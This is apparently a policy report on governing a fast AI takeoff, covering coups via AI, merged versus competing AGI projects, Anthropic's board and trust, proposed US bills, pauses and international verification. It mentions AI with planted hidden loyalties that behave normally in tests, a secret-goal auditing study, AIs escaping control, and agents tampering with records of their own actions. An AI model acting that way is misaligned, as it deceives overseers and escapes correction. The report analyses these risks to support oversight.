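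An AI could also have a hidden loyalty to one person, behaving normally in tests and everyday use until it had a chance to serve them. A chief executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy could plant the loyalty, and AI systems that build their successors could pass it on. Armies and ministries might then install those successors without knowing about the loyalty. The plotters wouldn't have to control every weapon, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

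Compartmentalisation makes hidden loyalties easier to plant because fewer people see how the company trains its models. A merger could also make them harder to find. If three independent teams each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there is a 78% chance that at least one does, compared with 40% for a single team. But each team needs proper access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Competitors normally have no better access than the fourth team, and none to models that a company uses only internally.

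A small group could instead keep the strongest AI for itself. The group would have superhuman help with hacking, weapons design and planning, while the army, the courts and other companies had only older systems. Executives or officials might at first restrict access for security reasons, with no coup in mind. Companies already get a mild version of this advantage from deploying AI internally, and a fast takeoff would enlarge it. Centralisation matters most to this risk because, with only one frontier developer, nobody else would have a comparable system to defend with.

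An attempted coup could also end with people losing control of the AI. The plotters would have to trust AI with weapons while keeping the usual overseers away, and an AI with aims of its own could exploit both. Nobody is known to have attempted a coup in any of these ways, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is.

### One Western project or several?

Hadshar and Davidson also compared one Western (meaning mostly American) AGI project with several in a paper for Forethought. A merger would end the race between companies, but they think the benefit might be modest, because teams inside one project could still compete and regulation might restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products when customers can tell the difference.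 These benefits would be smaller in a closed takeoff, since neither customers nor competitors could examine the most important models.

A merger could calm or intensify the race with China. Pooling American compute could lengthen the lead, giving the project time to slow down later. But China might merge its own companies in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also hold the project back. And if politicians had presented the merger to voters as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to approve a pause, even with a longer lead.

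Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any single company, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. It wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would probably have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the White House, because the president's limited time wouldn't be split among several projects.

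Congress could require the project to sell access to its models, publish its risk assessments and stay out of political lobbying, but Forethought argues that such rules are easier to abandon than competition. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its AI only while someone could force it to.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call this very uncertain. They doubt that the added security would keep China out, so it doesn't change their conclusion. They think how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, but it is hard to turn into advice, because good versions of both depend on the same government doing its job well.

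### Would fewer developers be safer?

The case against merging AI projects is much weaker if people are likely to lose control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and they haven't modelled how to weigh it against the risk of a coup.

Someone who thinks the risk of an AI escaping human control is higher has a strong reason to want fewer developers. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of building such an AI, there is a 27% chance that at least one does. As with theft, merging the developers helps less if they have the same weaknesses.

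Suppose a merger would reduce the risk of loss of control by a fifth but add three percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes power. If both outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only when the risk of loss of control is above 15%. If the merger halved that risk, the threshold would be 6%. If China responded by racing so hard that the merger didn't reduce the risk at all, the merger wouldn't be worthwhile at any level of risk. People who agree about the risk of a coup can therefore disagree about a merger if they differ on alignment or on China.

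Another objection is that several companies under one government may not check each other much. The same officials could give all of them secret orders, and a president who wanted AI for an illegal purpose would need only one willing company. If three companies each have a 50% chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 12.5%, compared with 50% for a single project that is as likely to refuse as each company.

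Other companies are more useful for detecting abuse and defending against it. Their AI could help Congress, the courts or journalists find out what the willing company was doing, and help other institutions protect their networks. But this works only if these companies are nearly as advanced as the willing one and free to choose their customers. If one company is years ahead of two others, the country is only a little safer than it would be with a monopoly.

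Forethought suggests ways to stop the leader from getting that far ahead. The government could make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so buyers of those weights would be about a year behind. If progress became ten times as fast, they would be about five weeks behind. A rule based on compute would therefore keep the gap in ability roughly constant during a takeoff, while a rule that allowed a fixed delay would let it grow. But selling weights creates more copies that thieves could target.

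### One body trains, many companies sell

Hadshar and Davidson also mention a compromise between one project and several. A central body would do only safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Private companies would adapt its models for particular uses and sell access to them. In a more detailed version, more than five companies would do this, and the central body would not be allowed to sell AI services or lobby politicians.

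This could stop companies from racing to train bigger models without giving one organisation control over how everyone uses AI. It might also help expose hidden loyalties, if the companies received the weights and enough information about the training. If six companies each had a 40% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. Without that access, the arrangement could be worse than ordinary competition, because a loyalty planted in the shared model could end up in every company's products.

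The proposal does less to limit exclusive access. The central body would still need AI to help with its research, so its staff would have the strongest models before anyone else. During a fast takeoff, a few weeks of exclusive access could give them a large advantage. The boundary between the two stages is also hard to enforce, since companies now improve their models a lot after pre-training and could race one another at that stage instead. The split is a promising way to limit a monopoly's commercial power, but on its own it wouldn't stop insiders from using the best models to seize power.

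### Who could overrule Anthropic's leaders?

Even without a merger, a few people have a great deal of power over frontier AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The board had the legal authority, but OpenAI couldn't function without its staff. If AI did most of the research, employees would have much less influence, whether they wanted to bring a chief executive back or force one out.

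Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, has a more elaborate system. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an October filing for investors, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of the board. The trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

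Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders would keep this vote even if they gave away 98% of their shares, but they have to use it as a group. If most of them can't agree, the special share's votes follow the public shareholders' votes. This makes Anthropic less dependent on one person than Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone controls most of the votes.

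| Group | What it controls | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | Staff can decide a dispute over one of the four |
| Co-founders | The other three directors and most shareholder votes | Their special share expires once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | They can't normally change a result if the founders agree |
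| Employees | Votes on a few specified matters | They have no general vote through their special shares |

The trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive over the objections of the other three, but only if all four agreed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), if the trust chooses someone for one of its four seats, or tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and pass the decision to a staff vote. If the staff backed the founders, the trust might have only three dependable votes out of seven. This is probably what the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz means in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

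In October one of the trust's four board seats was also empty, so the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. So the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the others by themselves. The trust's governing agreement also wasn't public then, so outsiders couldn't tell how someone might change or dissolve it.

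The trust can't directly order the company to stop a training run, because the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they disliked a decision, they could advise the company or replace directors, who could then replace managers. In a fast takeoff, the company might build another generation of AI before the new directors first met.

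The trustees would also have to recognise the danger in time. In October they were a global-health executive, the head of CNAS, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees could hire technical advisers, but they would still depend on the company for information about its internal models.

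The arrangement protects Anthropic well from investors who want quicker profits, but much less well from a majority of founders who have the staff's support. That could be good if the founders are more careful than the people who would replace them. Board votes also don't determine who can use the strongest internal models or change their instructions, and someone with that access might be able to seize power without winning any vote.

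### What changes under a president?

If the government took charge of the company's AI, the trust and the founders' share would matter much less. Officials could classify the work, and trustees without clearances could not see what they were supposed to oversee. A president or agency head could give orders about the models even if the company still legally owned them.

Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders, so state control could in principle be more accountable than company control. Congress can also withhold money, and courts can rule orders illegal. But these checks depend on information and take time. Members of Congress can't restrain a project they don't know about, and the next election might come too late in a takeoff that lasted months.

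A president also commands much of the state already, whereas a company leader planning a coup would have to overcome the army and police. In February 2026 Anthropic could resist the Pentagon's demands because it was a separate company with its own leaders. In a government project, the people running the AI would have to disobey their superiors to resist such demands, and there would be fewer of these people once AI did most of the work.

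Dividing control would reduce the danger from both sides. For example, the company could run the models, an agency could approve military uses, and an independent body with its own technical staff could inspect the records. Someone who wanted to misuse the AI would then need help from several institutions, much as past rulers needed help from several groups. This would work only if each institution could refuse in practice, and for that it would need legal protection and access to the systems.

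### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer, and their citizens can't vote for the American or Chinese officials who might control one. These countries would depend on AI access that one or two states could withdraw. While several companies compete, a government that can't get a good deal from one can try another. Forethought expects a single project to provide less access, leaving the rest of the world with much less power. Reduced access could have severe effects if AI were doing much of the work in medicine, industry and defence.

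Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows the risk of relying on informal promises. In 1943 the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a role in the American-led project. Three years later Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. Most members of Congress hadn't known about the agreement because it was secret. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, six years after the Act. A country that lost access to AI during a fast takeoff wouldn't have that long to catch up.

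Countries that gave up their own projects for a share of AI's benefits, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would have little to fall back on if a later American government broke its promise to share them. Even if the United States kept its promise, it could provide models too late, because a delay of a few months in a fast takeoff could leave an ally far behind.

Chinese open-weight models offer a partial alternative, since nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. But users still need chips to run these models, and China could stop publishing new models. A government that used a foreign model in its ministries, whether American or Chinese, would also have to consider whether the model had a hidden loyalty.

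A few countries have leverage over the leading states. Taiwan has its chip factories, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Like a blockade of Taiwan, this leverage works best before a takeoff, while the leader still needs new chips. These countries would do best to negotiate early, in agreements that the legislatures on both sides know about, and to ask for model weights that they can run on their own hardware. The leading states may refuse, since every government with a copy would have to protect it from thieves. They would probably prefer to offer access through their own data centres, where they could cut it off at any time.

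## What rules at home and agreements abroad could reduce the dangers?

Countries without a frontier developer have little control over a takeoff, so most of the rules that matter would have to come from countries with one, above all the United States. Secrecy makes such rules harder to enforce. In a closed project, a rule will probably fail unless someone independent has the clearance to inspect the work, someone has the power to stop it, and warnings reach people who aren't running the project.

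### Safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse asked experts how the US government could run a centralised AGI project more safely, without arguing for or against having one. The paper mentions four priorities but lists only three: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay willing to abandon the sprint, and plan from the start for what it will do once it has AGI. Seven safety features would put these priorities into practice.

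| Safety feature | How it would work | How well it survives secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Staff report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in compute, and when a model shows a listed ability | Well inside the project, but Congress isn't among the recipients |
| Pauses | Any technical worker can halt a training run | Well, because the person who carries out the halt is on site |
| Board | Outside experts approve large training runs and internal uses | Well, if Congress guarantees the members' access |
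| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the risk | Partly, since both teams belong to the project |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises | Partly, since few outsiders could challenge its estimates |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check treaties | Well, because most of the work needn't be secret |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits what AI systems may do and how far they may speed up research | Only if human reviewers can keep up |

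The warning system would copy CRITIC, which American agencies have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In an AGI project, warnings would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch and the two oversight teams. Congress might hear through an inspector general, but the Pentagon's inspector general reports findings to it only twice a year, far too rarely for a fast takeoff. Adding a few cleared members of Congress to the list of recipients would take little effort.

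A junior researcher who saw something alarming could have a training run halted at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. One designated colleague would carry out the halt and have no contact with the model, so that the model couldn't persuade them to refuse. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the halt. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say on restarting.

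If 500 technical staff each raised a false alarm every five years, and each alarm stopped training for an hour, the project would lose only about 1% of its training time. A saboteur could abuse the rule, but each alarm would stop training for only an hour or so.

Congress would give the board its legal powers, and its members would have the same access as on-site contractors. Technical teams would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. They would do this before and after pre-training, before internal deployment, and before giving the model access to more systems or data. Each step would need a supermajority.

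One possible model is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, which can have no more than three of its five members from one party. Requiring four votes under that rule would make it harder for a president to rely on allies, because at least one vote would have to come from outside the board's largest party.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following the rules would probably mean long pauses. A government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to relax the rules instead. Faster research would also be harder to oversee. If AI made research 30 times as fast, reviewing it might take 30 times as many hours, and a team of 200 would have to grow to 6,000. The paper recommends a hard limit on the speed-up, but the limit would use up the project's lead unless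 rivals accepted one too.

### What could governments require of companies?

Most of these safeguards would also make sense for private companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require independent evaluators to test models before internal deployment, or place inspectors inside the companies. America's nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants. In a secretive company, an on-site inspector is more useful than a written report because the company has less control over what the inspector sees. But the inspector still needs permission to report findings to someone outside the company.

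To slow an intelligence explosion, a government could limit how much a company's AI may improve within a given period. It could also work with data-centre operators on ways to pause AI research without shutting off other customers. This would let a second organisation stop the work, but only if the developer rents its computers. Google, for example, owns many of the data centres it uses, so it would be both the developer and the operator.

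Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except its favourite. A threshold that applies to any company with a sufficiently capable model would reduce this danger, though officials would still have to decide which companies had crossed it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider requiring some tests and uses of AIs that do research to take place on isolated networks, so that the AIs can't escape or leak their findings.

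Other measures would prepare society for a takeoff that nobody manages to slow. Governments could write emergency plans, give courts and legislators AI tools of their own, and publish the instructions that official AI systems follow, though classification could easily undermine this last measure. Better medical defences against engineered viruses would also help, and they are less vulnerable to secrecy because stockpiled treatments work whether or not the public knows what the latest model can do.

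### Two very different bills

The main AI safety bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating as a possible alternative. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two. Both would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

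Ackerman complained about the draft's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the other conditions may matter more. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A plan to use AI for a coup might therefore not qualify.

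The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Hashim reports that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. If AI progress were ten times faster than before, developers would make what used to be a month of progress in those 72 hours, and ten months of progress during a month-long court case. But court review would protect companies from a government that blocked models for political reasons, which is a reasonable worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Officials could be allowed to stop a model for a few days on their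 own, but need a judge's approval for anything longer.

Hashim says Anthropic's draft bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft left out some ideas, such as pacing AI development, partly because they were too new to turn into law. Mowshowitz replies that Congress will treat a circulated draft as what the company is asking for.

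The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

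Their summary, which they issued before introducing the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a much higher threshold, that of exceeding human ability.

The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has such traits. This is a strong objection to the wording on deception, since the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with records of what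 they had done. The sponsors could answer it by specifying how capable a system would have to be for the ban to apply.

| | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Evaluators who certify themselves, and whom the developer may pay | A new federal department |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The new department |
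| Who hears a warning | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours | The new department, which would monitor models at every stage |
| Main weakness in a fast takeoff | Court cases take too long | Someone has to create the department first |

Both proposals rely on a civilian department that might lose access if the Pentagon or an intelligence agency took over the work. Neither seemed close to becoming law. Some current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules.

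### Slowing down by choice

Companies have paused some AI work without waiting for Congress to act. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

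According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The company also reviews models before staff can use them. These changes deal with a specific failure and would work in a closed project, but OpenAI itself decides when to stop a job's output and what to tell outsiders.

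Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay wasn't a response to an incident. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This seems plausible, because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and can use what it learns when training starts, and other companies didn't have to wait. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents a theft or gives researchers time to find a flaw.

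Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new model takes six months to build, the wait adds about 8% to the development time. If a takeoff cut that time to 18 days, the same wait would add 78%. A fixed wait therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which is also when a company would be most tempted to abandon it.

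On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

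Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word of an N-word text, given the words before it, its perplexity on that text is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and inspectors could calculate it without seeing how the company trained the model.

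Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at AI research, which is a serious flaw in a limit on takeoff. A mix of measures, including tests of research ability, would be harder to evade.

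Any agreement between competitors also raises an antitrust problem. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

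American law generally lets a company delay its own product but restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. The threat of lawsuits could therefore discourage joint pauses and leave only unilateral ones, which do less to slow the field. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is reasonable, because companies could use a broad exemption to keep out smaller competitors. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other.

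### Is the race a trust dilemma?

An American law wouldn't slow China, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries could agree to hold back, because they are in a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is better for each side whatever the other does.

Changing a single payoff can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. This table shows the payoffs to one state, using Katzke and Futerman's numbers for the trust dilemma and replacing their 2 with a 12 for the prisoner's dilemma.

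| What the state does | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races (trust dilemma) | 2 | 1 |
| Races (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 1 |

If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing in the trust dilemma is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, about 11%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections needn't be perfect.

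But the threshold depends on how attractive it is to race alone. If racing alone were worth 8, the state would have to be at least 33% sure that its rival would hold back. At 9.5 it would have to be 67% sure, and above 10 no amount of trust would persuade it to hold back itself. Katzke and Futerman use a low number because they think a state that races alone risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A leader who thinks alignment is easy would choose a much higher one. Roll Call reports that Trump said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That sounds closer to a prisoner's dilemma, though he had begun using "superintelligence" for AI in general.

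In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

Company leaders sometimes talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such statements are weak evidence, because a conditional promise requires no action until the condition is met.

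### What could inspectors check?

Inspections have to show that a state is keeping its promise without exposing secrets that would endanger it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whose work Katzke and Futerman use, think the conflict between these two aims is the main reason arms-control treaties are rare. The conflict is acute for AI because inspectors who can read a company's code could copy its best ideas, and a complete list of data centres would also show saboteurs where to strike.

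Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would fail, because civilian and military AI look alike and both are spreading through the economy. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, which they expected to require huge, distinctive data centres. That argument has weakened since they made it in December 2024, because companies now use the same chips to serve customers and to run AIs that do research, and observers can't tell which of these a large data centre is doing.

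| What inspectors want to check | How they could do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Suppliers' records, tracking from factory to data centre, inspections | Chips that owners bought before tracking began |
| Data centres and power use | Satellite and infrared images, building plans | Small sites are easier to hide |
| Large training runs | Cameras and monitoring at sites big enough for one | Companies may learn to train across many small sites |
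| Algorithmic progress | Mostly whistleblowers | New ideas leave no physical trace |

Several of these methods come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that spreading training over many small sites would make hidden computers harder to find, but that whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work.

Most proposals focus on large training runs as a proxy for dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that banning dangerous AI directly isn't practical while people understand the dangers so poorly. Inspectors would first rule out computers too small for a large run, sparing their owners further checks, and then verify that nobody was using the rest for one.

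A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a training run at the limit will achieve as much in three years as a run 27 times as large would today. Governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its level each year to offset this. If progress were ten times as fast, they would have to cut it by a factor of about 59,000 in a year. A compute limit could therefore help prevent an intelligence explosion, but would be nearly useless for controlling one already under way.

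Some rules could be built into chips. Hastings-Woodhouse describes designs that would work only with a valid licence, or that could not be connected into large clusters. Prototypes of a more flexible version might take 18 months of concerted work. If every new chip then had such a mechanism and the world's stock kept growing 2.25-fold a year, chips without it would make up a fifth of the total after two years. Even on that optimistic schedule, most chips would not have the controls until around 2030.

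### MIRI's plan to halt development

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could later use it to halt development, possibly for decades, until researchers were confident they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want a halt because they expect near-term superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. But they argue that even people who disagree should want the ability to stop.

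Building the ability to halt AI development before deciding whether to use it is sensible, because setting up chip tracking and training inspectors takes years, while the evidence for a halt might appear in weeks. But once governments can stop AI development, they can also use that power to protect favoured companies or block work they dislike.

Barnett and Scher rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for locking in a bad political order. They rate an American national project as high-risk for all of these except misuse. The ratings are their own judgements and depend on the halt working. Barnett and Scher also admit that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and wouldn't be a complete strategy.

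In a later MIRI plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe AI. The research ban addresses the weakness of a fixed compute limit, but it would be the hardest part to check and the most intrusive, since governments would have to monitor what scientists work on.

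### Cheating, enforcement and the cost of delay

A state might sign such an agreement and continue in secret. According to the growth model from earlier in this report, a hidden project with a twentieth of a leading company's compute would improve its software at 5% to 17% of that company's pace, so it would take six to 20 years to match a year of the company's progress. However, if the halt came in the middle of a takeoff, the hidden project might start with models that were already close to dangerous, so an agreement is much safer if it begins early.

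Enforcement is harder. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman answer that a country building superintelligence would probably provoke conflict with or without a treaty. Even if so, nobody could safely bomb China or the United States over a suspicious building. More realistically, the other side could punish cheating by resuming its own work or cutting off chip supplies. The United States and its allies have much more control over chips, so China might doubt that it could punish American cheating.

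A pause could also benefit whoever is less careful. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent unilateral ban as going too far but accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. China's best public models are only some months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if it paused for much longer than that. The bill directs the government to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but it wouldn't require these measures to be in place before the American pause began.

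A long halt could also end in a sudden jump. If governments stopped training but let chip production continue at its recent rate, there would be five times as many chips after two years. The first company to restart could then train a far larger model than anyone had tested. To avoid this, an agreement would have to either limit chip production too or raise the permitted scale of training gradually.

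These objections are stronger against one country pausing alone than against a joint agreement, but there was little sign of such an agreement in 2026. Chinese president Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits to AI, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for "basic inspections and safety standards". Roll Call's report from that week mentions no AI deal, and says Trump told the United Nations he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

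The two governments could start with something smaller than a treaty. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing information about AI incidents, which would help both sides avoid accidents without revealing how their best models work. The governments could also test verification methods together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 with seismic instruments for checking a limit on underground nuclear tests agreed 14 years earlier.
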